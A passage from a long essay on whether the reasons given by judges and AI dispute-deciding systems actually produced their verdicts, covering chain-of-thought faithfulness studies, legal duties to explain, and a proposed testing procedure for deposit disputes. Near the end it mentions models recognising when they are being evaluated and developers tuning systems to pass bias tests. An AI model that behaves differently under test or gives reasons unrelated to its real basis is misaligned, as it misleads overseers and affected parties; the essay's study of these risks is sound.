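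A match rate of 61.9 per cent doesn't mean the other steps were dishonest. A person who works out an answer and states it at the end of the paragraph would also score badly on this measure. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong one would look undecided. And it can't be applied unchanged to a dispute about whom to believe, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

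Li and colleagues show that written reasoning can improve a model's answer without accurately showing when the model reached it. One 32-billion-parameter model got 98.3 per cent of a set of planning problems right, although its text agreed with a reading of its internal state on only about a third of the steps. Across five models, reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where this agreement was lowest. The association was moderate (correlation −0.42) and depended heavily on those planning problems.

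### Multi-step problems and questions of judgment

Written reasoning seems to affect a model's answer most when the model needs the result of one step to take the next. The science problems in Boppana's experiment were of this kind, as were many of the problems Scalena and colleagues kept, where a model might favor one answer with some confidence and then replace it as it wrote more. When a question mainly requires recall, the model often has the answer from the start and writes the reasoning alongside it. Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the problem. Boppana and colleagues stress the problem's difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary between the two cases depended more on which model family they tested.

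In a deposit dispute, calculating the interest owed on late rent takes several steps, but deciding whether to believe the tenant about a stain does not, and the model may well have settled on a preference before writing its first sentence about the inventory. This is an inference from results on recall questions, because none of these four studies tested disputes that depend on credibility or fairness. Sadhu and colleagues did track commitment in legal verdicts, but their method could not show whether the model committed before it named the law.

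If verdicts on such questions do settle early, putting the reasons first will not make them the basis of the verdict, and the model may still be explaining an answer it was already going to give. A stricter procedure might help. Tapwal and colleagues warn that a grader that reasons through set criteria before choosing can still shape its reasoning to fit a label it has seen. They instead have the grader score the texts only from notes it can no longer edit, which makes this harder. An adjudicating model could similarly record its findings about the inventory, the photographs and the stain, and a fresh run that never saw the letters could decide from those findings.

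A model may reach its verdict early and still base it on the reason it later gives. Its internal state could favour the tenant from the start because the file contains no inventory, just as an experienced adjudicator's hunch can come from noticing that the inventory is missing. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning shows whether the model needed to write about the inventory to reach its verdict. The tester has to change the file, for example by adding an inventory, to find out whether its absence affected the verdict.

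## What a duty to give reasons is worth if the reasons may not be operative

A landlord who loses "because there was no inventory" can challenge that reason on appeal, make an inventory for his next tenancy, or complain if the adjudicator later excuses another landlord who has none. He may also feel that someone took his case seriously. Only some of these uses of the stated reason depend on whether the missing inventory actually produced the verdict.

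| Purpose of giving reasons | Must the stated reasons be operative? | What the purpose depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an appeal court check the result | Mostly no on points of law, yes where the court defers to the judge | Whether the reasons support the verdict |
| Committing the decider to treat later cases alike | No | Whether anyone holds the decider to the stated reason |
| Disciplining the decision | Partly | Whether failing to find good reasons would change the verdict |
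| Telling the loser what to change | Yes, and one operative reason may not be enough | Whether acting on the reasons would change the outcome |
| Exposing bias | Yes, for a reader with only one opinion | Whether the opinion mentions the improper influence, or someone can compare many opinions |
| Respecting the parties | Disputed | What the decider owes them |

The answer on discipline follows from the evidence on drafting, which suggests that writing reasons can improve a verdict only if the decider has not already settled on it. The other answers need more argument.

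### Appeals and later cases

On a point of law, an appeal court has little need to know the judge's real reason, because it can uphold the result on other grounds. But it usually defers to a trial judge on which witnesses to believe, because she saw them testify and it has only a transcript. If she writes "I found the tenant credible", deferring to her makes sense only if the tenant's evidence persuaded her. If she was actually persuaded by the landlord's rude letter, the court is relying on a judgment of credibility that she never really made. Appeals therefore depend most on the judge's stated reasons being her real ones when the appeal court is least able to check whether they are.

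The second purpose, consistency, comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whose 1995 article *Giving Reasons* argued that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The reason "because there was no inventory" applies to every landlord without one, so an adjudicator who gives it commits herself, at least provisionally, to ruling the same way in those cases.

Giving a reason commits an adjudicator to applying it in later cases, which can constrain even a dishonest one. Suppose an adjudicator rules against a landlord because she dislikes him, but cites his lack of an inventory. A month later, she hears the case of a landlord she likes, who also has no inventory. If she rules against him too, she is applying her false reason as a real rule. If she excuses him, anyone who compares the two rulings can see the inconsistency.

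A judge's stated reasons constrain her later rulings only if someone compares the rulings, and even then she may be able to find a defensible difference between the cases. A language model that decides each dispute in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier reasons, so those reasons do not constrain its later rulings unless the operator supplies the past rulings or checks new ones against them.

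### A true reason can be useless advice

Reasons are supposed to help a losing party do better next time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests whether language models' explanations do this for people whose requests were refused under a set of rules. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly said that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. A family that reduced its assets on this advice and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

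Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. (Telling a student to apply for a different grant doesn't count.) Let x be the facts of the refused request, D the rules that decide it, and Δ the cited facts that the applicant could change. The explanation is recourse-valid if there is some case y that differs from x only in the facts in Δ, and

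D(y) = allow

A reason, R, is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal when no smaller set within it is. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ includes at least one fact from every R, not counting what the person is asking for. If the reasons have no facts in common, an explanation that cites only one of them always fails. If they all share a fact, citing any one of them in full is enough.

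To see how often this matters, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that give exact answers. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, no single correct reason was enough in 95 to 100 per cent of refusals with at least two independent reasons. The exception was a set of access rules in which every reason involved the person's role, so changing the role dealt with all of them.

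Arunkumar V then drew 420 refusals from the seven systems, half with several reasons and half with one, and scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. By default, the prompt asked for two to four sentences for an official log. On refusals with several reasons, the five most advanced models gave recourse-valid explanations 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The rates were 44 to 97 per cent for four mid-sized open models and 23 to 70 per cent for eleven small ones. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37 per cent would have left the person refused again.

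When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were true didn't reveal which explanations would fail. Arunkumar V scored each check by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen explanation that would work if acted on above one that wouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the small models, a check for true reasons scored 0.93 when there was only one reason for the refusal and 0.49 when there were several. Arunkumar V also used three language models as judges. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations one of the top two marks out of five. Asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of them scored 0.97, but another scored only 0.67.

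The simplest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the refusal, which raised the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models on which Arunkumar V tried it. Even when asked for every rule, the small models succeeded 90 per cent of the time when a refusal had two reasons, but only 43 per cent when it had four or more.

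These figures are generous to the models, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, whether or not it suggests that change. When the three small models had to say exactly what to change, following their advice to the letter got the request allowed in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. Some people can't do anything. Between 45 and 86 per cent of the benefit refusals with several reasons were hopeless once Arunkumar V held fixed the facts an applicant can't change, such as citizenship. (That is a share of all possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants, and the study didn't measure whether models tell people when no change would help.)

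The models in this study were explaining decisions already reached by applying rules, so their own motives weren't in question. Their explanations often failed because the refusals had more than one sufficient ground. The landlord who lacked both an inventory and photographs had the same problem, since supplying only the inventory barely improved his chances. If the adjudicator also disliked his letter, a complete list of his legal failings would still leave out something he needed to change. Useful advice therefore has to cover everything that would be enough to defeat him again, not just one true and operative reason.

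### The debate over judicial candor

In his 1987 article *In Defense of Judicial Candor*, David Shapiro asked who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor". Richard Fallon quotes the line in *A Theory of Judicial Candor* and answers that almost no one would, "though perhaps more than one might expect".

Shapiro argued mainly that giving reasons restrains judges because others can attack those reasons. A judge who feels free to misstate her reasons can avoid the criticism that her real ones would attract. Schwartzman notes that Shapiro also expected candor to reduce public cynicism and wondered whether he was defending a kind of rule-utilitarianism. On that view, judges should follow a general rule of candor because its benefits add up over many cases, even if they are hard to see in any one case.

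Scott Idleman replied in 1995 with what he called a prudential theory, which holds that judges have to weigh candor against other needs of the courts. In Schwartzman's summary, Idleman's concerns included the courts' public standing, good relations between judges, and the clarity and continuity of legal doctrine. Other critics of strict candor argued that people may be less willing to obey a controversial judgment if its author is frank, or that openly sacrificing one basic value to another can do harm.

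The law professor and judge Guido Calabresi saw a choice of that last kind in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The US Supreme Court stopped a medical school from reserving places for minority applicants but allowed universities to consider race as one factor among others. Justice Powell's opinion relied on the educational benefits of a diverse student body. In a talk on judicial sincerity, Schwartzman describes Calabresi's view that the Court faced a tragic choice between equality of opportunity and correcting past racial injustices, and created a "legal subterfuge" instead of choosing.

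If Calabresi was right, the subterfuge may have spared the country a bitter argument. But for decades, universities defended their admissions policies by appealing to diversity, and opponents attacked them in the same terms. Powell's stated reason shaped what universities did whether or not it was his real reason, much as Schauer's account would predict. As a result, people argued about diversity when they might have argued about racial justice.

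Schwartzman points out that both sides of the prudential debate rely on speculative claims about consequences. He also thinks that defending honesty only by its consequences misses why lying is wrong, since we don't usually think people should tell the truth merely because it works out well. He argues that because courts impose their decisions by force, they owe the people subject to that force a justification those people can, at least in principle, understand and accept. Judges therefore have to publish their legal grounds, and publishing false ones defeats the purpose, because nobody can then examine the real ones.

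One objection is that a legal argument is just as easy to examine even if the judge doesn't believe it. The landlord can check whether the missing inventory supports the verdict without knowing what the adjudicator believes. I would have no answer to this if he only wanted to read the argument, but he may also want to challenge it.

If he shows that the inventory argument is mistaken, an adjudicator who relied on it has a reason to change her ruling, while one who didn't will look for another argument. This seems to be the best case that respect for the parties requires more than a sound justification, because inviting someone to answer an argument is hardly respectful when the answer can't affect anything. It supports requiring operative reasons rather than sincere ones, because a self-deceived adjudicator believes the inventory argument and will still look for another one if it fails.

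Some writers ask less of judges. When Chief Justice John Roberts voted in 2012 to uphold a central part of the US health insurance law, the Affordable Care Act, some commentators thought he was protecting his own legacy and the Court's. Hageman discusses that vote in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning* and argues that extralegal reasons require legal justifications "and no more". Krotoszynski (2022) takes the opposite side in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*. He contrasts candor with the use of makeweights, arguments that a judge includes to fill out an opinion, and thinks constitutional doctrines limit judges' discretion better when they are based on sincere reasons.

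In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, Cohen (2010) asks when legal decision makers may lie. The most sympathetic cases are probably those in which a decision maker's job requires her to give reasons that are not her own. An adjudicator may have to apply a rule about inventories that she thinks foolish, and a judge who writes for a panel has to include arguments that only her colleagues accept. Neither usually needs to lie. The adjudicator can write "the review panel requires an inventory, and there was none", which is true and is why she ruled as she did. Lying is harder to avoid when a decision maker could never publish her real ground, such as a fear of riots.

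In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon separates obligations of candor, which a judge is highly culpable for breaching, from ideals that even the best judges don't fully meet. This is a sensible way to assign blame. A judge who knowingly gives a false reason has breached an obligation, while one who fails to notice that a rude letter affected her has fallen short of an ideal. Enforcing the obligation would therefore do little about unconscious influences, which may account for much of what the experiments on judges found.

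### Sound reasons for a biased choice

If a sound public justification is all that a court owes the parties, it should be enough even when the law permits either result. Suppose an adjudicator hears 100 disputes over tenants' deposits in which the evidence is so evenly balanced that she could reasonably rule either way. Half the tenants have local surnames and half foreign ones. She rules for 35 of the 50 with local surnames but only 15 of the 50 with foreign ones. The disputes are otherwise alike, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. All 100 opinions are well argued, and she believes the reasons she gives in them.

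An appeal court that read these opinions one by one would uphold them all. Each verdict would also count as justified under Wasserstrom's distinction between discovery and justification, since the reasons support the result. Yet about 20 tenants who lost would have won if the judge had treated them as she treated the others. She gave each of them sound reasons for losing, but equally sound reasons supported the opposite ruling, so the reasons she gave can't explain why she ruled against them.

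Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that when several outcomes are justifiable, the rightness of the one a court chooses depends partly on whether we can defend the process that produced it. Nobody could defend a process in which surnames settle close cases, even if the court added a good opinion afterwards.

A defender of public justification could reply that the adjudicator was at fault for treating tenants unequally, not for failing to give reasons. This is partly right. If she had secretly tossed a coin in each close case, her stated reasons would have been just as incomplete, but tenants with foreign surnames would have had no more cause to complain than anyone else. The harm therefore comes largely from her real ground for deciding, and the opinions matter because they conceal it.

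A stricter duty of honesty wouldn't have revealed the bias either. She doesn't know that surnames affect her, so she already meets Schwartzman's standard of sincerity, and a duty to disclose everything she knows would add nothing. Someone would have to compare her rulings to find the bias. Her opinions would help, because a researcher could check whether she accepts a kind of evidence from one group of tenants and rejects it from the other. Even reasons that aren't operative can help to expose bias, if there are enough of them and someone is allowed to look for the pattern.

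The example is invented but plausible. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, each judge's explanation was respectable on its own, and a problem emerged only when comparing the two defendants.

### Whether AI should meet a higher standard

If judges' stated reasons are unreliable too, it may seem unfair to reject an AI system for the same fault. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made this parity argument in 2019. They worried that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. When we ask a person to justify a decision, we expect her to explain her beliefs, aims and reasons, not describe her neurons. They concluded that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should generally be of the same kind, and that regulators shouldn't insist on an account of its inner workings.

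Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, goes further and defends replacing judges with AI if its opinions are good enough. His test, named after the folk hero John Henry, who raced a steam drill, compares a program with perhaps ten average performers on the same ten tasks. A panel of experts marks the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person. When the task is writing judicial opinions, the panel would mark how persuasive they are.

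Volokh asks an AI judge for reasons that support its decision, not for an account of how it reached the decision. He accepts that the two may differ, and calls this "a similarity to human judges, not a difference". People often can't tell why they believed a particular witness, so they offer an explanation they hope will persuade.

In his proposed design, the AI judge would write a persuasive opinion for each possible result and then choose the result with the most persuasive one. The strength of the stated reasons would then produce the verdict, which we can't say of many judges' decisions. But the component that compares the opinions could be biased. If it rates arguments for polite tenants as slightly more persuasive, politeness will affect the verdict without appearing in the opinion.

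Volokh's panel would miss the surname bias because it marks opinions one at a time, and the biased adjudicator would pass easily. Volokh does want developers to make an AI judge ignore attributes such as race and to test it for prejudice. His argument depends heavily on those precautions, since persuasive opinions can't show that a judge is impartial.

A common reply to the parity argument is that judges are answerable for their decisions. A judge signs her opinions, faces criticism by name and can lose her job for taking bribes. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, because courts rarely let anyone test a judge's reasons. A government could also make the company or agency that runs a model answerable for the model's verdicts, perhaps under stricter rules than judges face.

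A better reply is that judges vary. Suppose one adjudicator in five rules against any landlord who writes rudely. A rude landlord with five disputes before different adjudicators can expect to lose about one of them for that reason. If a single model with the same habit replaced them all, he could lose all five, and an appeal to another copy of the model would probably fail too. Anyone who discovers a phrase that improves their chances with the model could also use it in every dispute. Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. This consistency is an advantage when the decisions are right, but it also makes errors more systematic.

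Other differences favour the model. A tester can rerun it on altered versions of the same dispute, which nobody can do with a judge. If the tester finds a bias, the developer can try to correct it for all later cases, whereas finding a bias in one judge reveals little about her colleagues.

The possibility of testing also weakens the parity argument as a defence of low standards. We excuse judges from proving what moved them largely because they can't prove it and because questioning them would do damage. An operator who could run the test overnight doesn't have the same excuse. Parity is still a good answer to anyone who would ban AI judges solely because their explanations might be rationalizations. But it doesn't establish which standard is right, and a person persuaded by it could equally decide to examine judges' patterns of rulings more closely.

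### The right result on the wrong rationale

Ebrahimi Afrouzi would object to an AI judge even if it made no mistakes. In his thought experiment, a "syntax monster" can predict every word that a human judge would write from patterns in earlier texts. A court replaces the judge with the monster, which orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's true answer is that certain arrangements of letters tend to follow others. That explains where the order came from but gives no reason why Tom ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems also reach their outputs through correlations, however accurate they become, so they will always lack the kind of rationale that a legal decision needs.

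The monster's ruling would come with an opinion identical to the judge's, but he thinks this makes no difference, because that opinion would no more be the basis of the decision than a good argument onlookers wrote afterward. He doesn't object to the monster replacing an economist who forecasts markets, because a forecast only has to be accurate.

His standard for judges is deliberately low. A judge who mechanically follows a bad rule meets it, since a rule is at least the right kind of thing to justify a decision. He replies to the parity argument that if judges' real grounds were never reasons at all, that would discredit human courts without making AI ones acceptable. He doesn't believe this is true of judges, though he admits that juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts, are a difficult case for him.

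The argument is weakest where it moves from "the system works by correlation" to "its verdict has no basis in legal reasons". Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that a judge's reasoning arises from the activity of her neurons but doesn't reduce to it. A defender of AI could say the same about a model's reasoning and its arithmetic. He replies that the correlations in an AI system are already the higher level, which arises from the electrical activity in its circuits. But whether there is a further level, at which a model weighs a fact such as a missing inventory, depends partly on how particular models work. Lindsey and colleagues' preeclampsia test suggests that a medically relevant idea can affect a model's answer, and GPT-4o's verdicts in the war-crimes appeal depended on the precedent.

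Ebrahimi Afrouzi could accept all of this. The syntax monster would also rule differently if someone added an inventory to the file, because the human judge it predicts would too. The missing inventory would be an operative reason in the sense that it helped produce the verdict, but the monster would never have treated it as a reason. No counterfactual test could distinguish the monster from the judge, since their verdicts always match by design. His objection is therefore about what it takes to decide *for* a reason, and it would still apply even if researchers showed that a model's explanations were perfectly faithful.

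Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes transparency from legitimacy. He calls transparency an "easy" problem because we can imagine what a solution would look like, even if the problem isn't simple. The hard problem is whether law made by AI could have the same legitimacy as law made by people, even if the AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. We are content with a successful operation whether a surgeon or a robot performs it, but the authority of law may depend on people having deliberated about it.

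Avery also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine has written it. That matters to a government that wants people to obey its courts, but it can't show whether people are right. Their attitudes may also change as AI becomes more familiar. The landlord might reasonably want a person to decide whether he loses his home, but care much less about who decides on the carpet, as long as the reasons he receives tell him how to avoid losing again.

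## What to require of an AI system that decides disputes

An organisation that lets a language model decide deposit disputes has to choose how the model gives its reasons and who checks them. Legal rules on automated decisions already settle part of this. Some require the reasons that actually produced the decision, while others may accept any sensible explanation of the result.

### Explaining what a system actually did

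Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

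The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as too poor a risk. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so that score can hardly have been the reason for the refusal.

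The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This is a duty to give operative reasons. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain the difference. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining.

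The Court said that, for assessments like this one, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, but did not require it. Such an explanation in effect reports a counterfactual test, so it can mislead in the same way when more than one ground would have been enough on its own to produce the decision.

The Austrian court that referred the case also wanted the woman to be able to check the explanation. Its expert thought the company should disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require that list. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. So the person has a right to the real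 grounds but may have to trust the regulator or court to confirm them.

An operator who only forwards a model's stated reason, "because there was no inventory", may not have met this duty, since the model may have decided on other grounds. If a human adjudicator signs the ruling, the operator can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. That argument may fail, because in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023 the same Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A draft ruling that adjudicators nearly always sign looks similar, though a court would have to extend *SCHUFA* to cover it.

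American lenders have had a comparable duty since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit can obtain the specific principal reasons. The official commentary requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness the applicant can't see, such as the age of a car. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this rule puts faithfulness above plausibility. If it applied to deposit disputes, an adjudicator who was influenced by the tone of a party's letter might have to say so.

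Lenders could comply easily when they used scorecards that gave points for each factor. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people averaged 30 points for income and 20 for length of residence, and a rejected applicant scored 27 and 8. She fell 12 points short on residence and 3 on income, so the lender lists residence first. A language model has no scorecard, so its operator would have to estimate each factor's effect by experiment. The rule also lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against her, so she may get a true reason and still not know what to change.

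### The EU AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes AI that helps courts apply the law to facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so a model that drafts deposit rulings would probably qualify. The landlord would also have to believe that the ruling harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights. In a dispute about a carpet, the relevant right is presumably his right to property.

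The system's role concerns how the decision was made, but the "main elements" could be either the considerations that led the adjudicator to her decision or only the points in her written ruling. Unless the requirement includes a word like "actually", she could send the landlord her findings, add a sentence about the model's part in the process, and claim to have complied.

It isn't entirely clear when this right begins. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postpones only some obligations and types of system. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the main obligations for high-risk systems,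 so, read literally, it already applies. But the right covers only systems on the Annex III list, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems classified as high-risk through that list. A claimant would be safer relying on the later date.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It handles two-party cases without oral hearings, and both parties have to opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA now also offers it for some commercial disputes.

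The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds.

1. The parties upload their statements, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties can correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes an overview of the case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
3. The human arbitrator reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
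4. The AI drafts an award.
5. The human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it.

In arbitrations under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties never see the AI's analyses or its draft, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator changed anything. The rules require only that the draft contain "brief reasoning". The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part, and must issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetical errors but can't reconsider the decision. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. A party who suspects that the stated reasons were not the real ones would therefore struggle to prove it.

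The American Arbitration Association's website says that the tool does not decide cases on its own, but under the association's rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The words "revising as needed" are new; *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) mentioned only reviewing, validating and finalising. The website and the rules can both be accurate. But if an arbitrator signs a draft unchanged because it reads well, the award contains the model's reasons and omits her own reason for signing, which was that she saw nothing wrong with them.

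The procedure lets the parties catch a misread document before it affects the result, and it has the arbitrator settle the issues before the AI analyses them. But the software has to enforce that order, and it hasn't always done so. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list two repaired faults. One had let arbitrators move on to the amount of an award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. The other had let the program use its analysis of an issue before the analysis was complete.

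There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, which National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) traces to early testing. Neither figure measures whether the reasons in an award are true.

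Courts have said even less about this. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023 and since revised, makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their names, but it doesn't generally oblige them to describe the research and preparation behind a judgment. The US federal judiciary's 2025 interim guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. These documents are mainly about accuracy, confidentiality and responsibility, and a judge could follow them and still sign reasons that had nothing to do with her decision. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) cites a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, which found that courts were already using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks.

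### Designing the procedure

The operator of a system that decides deposit disputes should make the model write its reasons before its verdict, which takes almost no extra effort. But the model may already favour one side when it starts writing, so this order is weak evidence that the reasons led to the verdict.

A fixed list of issues does more. For a dispute about a stained carpet, the model might have to answer these questions every time:

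- Did the landlord claim before the deadline?
- Is the mark damage or ordinary wear?
- What evidence is there of the carpet's condition at the start of the tenancy?
- What evidence is there of who caused the mark?
- How much was the carpet worth, given its age?

The model should answer every question on the list, even if the first answer is enough to defeat the claim. A landlord who missed the deadline and also has no inventory then learns about both problems. The list also makes rulings easier to compare, and a tester can use it to choose which reasons to remove. But it doesn't fit every dispute. For example, none of the questions covers a landlord's claim that the tenant forged a receipt, so the parties need a chance to add an issue before the model begins.

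Neither measure shows whether a stated reason affected the verdict. To find out, the operator has to rerun the dispute with the reason removed, and again with changes to details that should not matter, such as the tone of a letter or a party's surname. The operator has to add the missing inventory to this landlord's own file to show him whether having one would have changed the verdict. A preference for polite tenants could affect thousands of disputes, and the operator can look for it in old files before the system goes into service and whenever the developer changes the model.

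Reruns also show that a verdict can depend partly on luck. In the invented figures from the counterfactual test, the tenant won 140 of 200 identical runs, so a landlord whose case was decided in a single run would have had a 30 per cent chance of winning. The operator could instead adopt the majority verdict from many runs and send close splits to a person. This would make verdicts steadier, but it wouldn't remove bias, since a rude letter from the tenant was enough to change the majority.

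Publishing the results lets outsiders look for patterns that no single party could see. A publication requirement needs to be clear about who has to publish. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law leaves employers considerable discretion over whether their tools fall under it, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

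Human review is the most popular safeguard and perhaps the easiest to overrate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system on tasks that included law-school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Fluent reasons may likewise make an adjudicator more likely to accept an AI system's verdict, even when it is wrong.

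An adjudicator who reviews an AI's draft decision is probably less likely to accept its mistakes if she first decides the dispute herself. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when the procedure made them think before using the advice, for instance by having them answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. People also liked such procedures less. Working out every dispute before opening the draft would use up much of the time the system is meant to save. A reasonable compromise is to require this for close splits and for a random tenth of the rest.

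The operator can also put a few deliberately wrong drafts in each adjudicator's queue and withdraw them before they reach the parties. If an adjudicator changes only one draft in 500, either the drafts are excellent or she isn't reading them, and the operator can tell which by checking whether she catches the planted errors.

### What the parties would receive

With all of this in place, the operator could send both parties a report like the following, which uses the figures from the invented test.

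> The system provisionally found that the landlord should return the deposit. He made his claim in time, but he has to prove that the tenant stained the carpet, and he has neither an inventory nor photographs from the start of the tenancy. We ran the dispute 200 times, and the tenant won 140 times. We then added evidence that the landlord did not have. When we added a signed inventory recording a clean carpet, the tenant still won 132 times out of 200. When we added photographs instead, she won 130 times, and when we added both, she won 40 times. For future tenancies, we advise the landlord to make an inventory and take photographs. We also made changes that should not affect the result. When we reworded the tenant's letter without changing its tone, she won 136 times. When we made it rude but kept the same facts, she won 96 times, so her politeness appears to have helped her. We have therefore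 withheld the provisional result. A human adjudicator will decide the dispute from the documents and a neutral statement of each side's case, which you can both correct before she reads it. The adjudicator will not see your letters, this report or the system's result. We did not test the parties' names, the length of their letters or the order in which the system read them. We test these yearly and publish the results on our website.

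This is much more useful to the landlord than "because there was no inventory", and it reveals an advantage for the tenant that the landlord could fairly complain about. But it describes only how the model tends to decide, not what produced a particular verdict. Following the advice doesn't guarantee a win either, since the tenant still won a fifth of the runs in which the landlord had both documents.

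The adjudicator may well rule for the tenant on the same evidence. She might object that she has lost a favourable result through no fault of her own, but she loses only the advantage her letter's nicer tone gave her. If the test had found that tone had no effect, the operator could have issued the result as usual, with a human reviewer's signature.

### How the safeguards can fail

A test can find only the influences that someone thought to test. The model in this example might also favour tenants whose letters mention children, or react to rudeness only when the writer's surname is foreign. Testing every combination is impractical. A clean report therefore means the operator found no problem among the factors it tried, and the report should list those factors.

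Testing more factors in each dispute also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a system with no bias will fail at least one test in about 40 per cent of disputes (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A stricter threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the operator would need more runs to detect a real effect. It is better to test most factors across many disputes in advance and repeat only a few of the tests in each dispute.

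The cost depends mostly on how small an effect the operator wants to detect. The sample report needs 200 runs of each of six versions of the file, which would cost $60 at an assumed five cents a run. Detecting effects of about four points takes roughly 2,100 runs of each version and would cost $630, which could exceed the amount in dispute. Someone also has to write a convincing inventory and check that nothing else in the file contradicts it, and that person's time may cost more than the computing. An operator could run the full test only when a party asks for it, though parties who don't suspect a bias won't ask.

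Once a test decides whether a system may operate, the developer has a reason to tune the system to the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A developer could tune a system less openly by training it on letters like those in the test. If the published test always makes letters rude by adding insults, this training could teach the model to ignore insults but still mark down curt or badly spelled letters. Language models may also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones well above chance.

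An independent tester can make this harder by using lightly edited real files and writing new edits each year. Publishing everything would let developers train on the test and let parties exploit any weakness it found, such as a preference for polite letters. The tester could publish the results and last year's edits but keep the current ones secret. If it finds a weakness that parties could easily exploit, it should give the developer a short, fixed time to correct it before publishing. In the meantime, the operator should send the affected disputes to a person.
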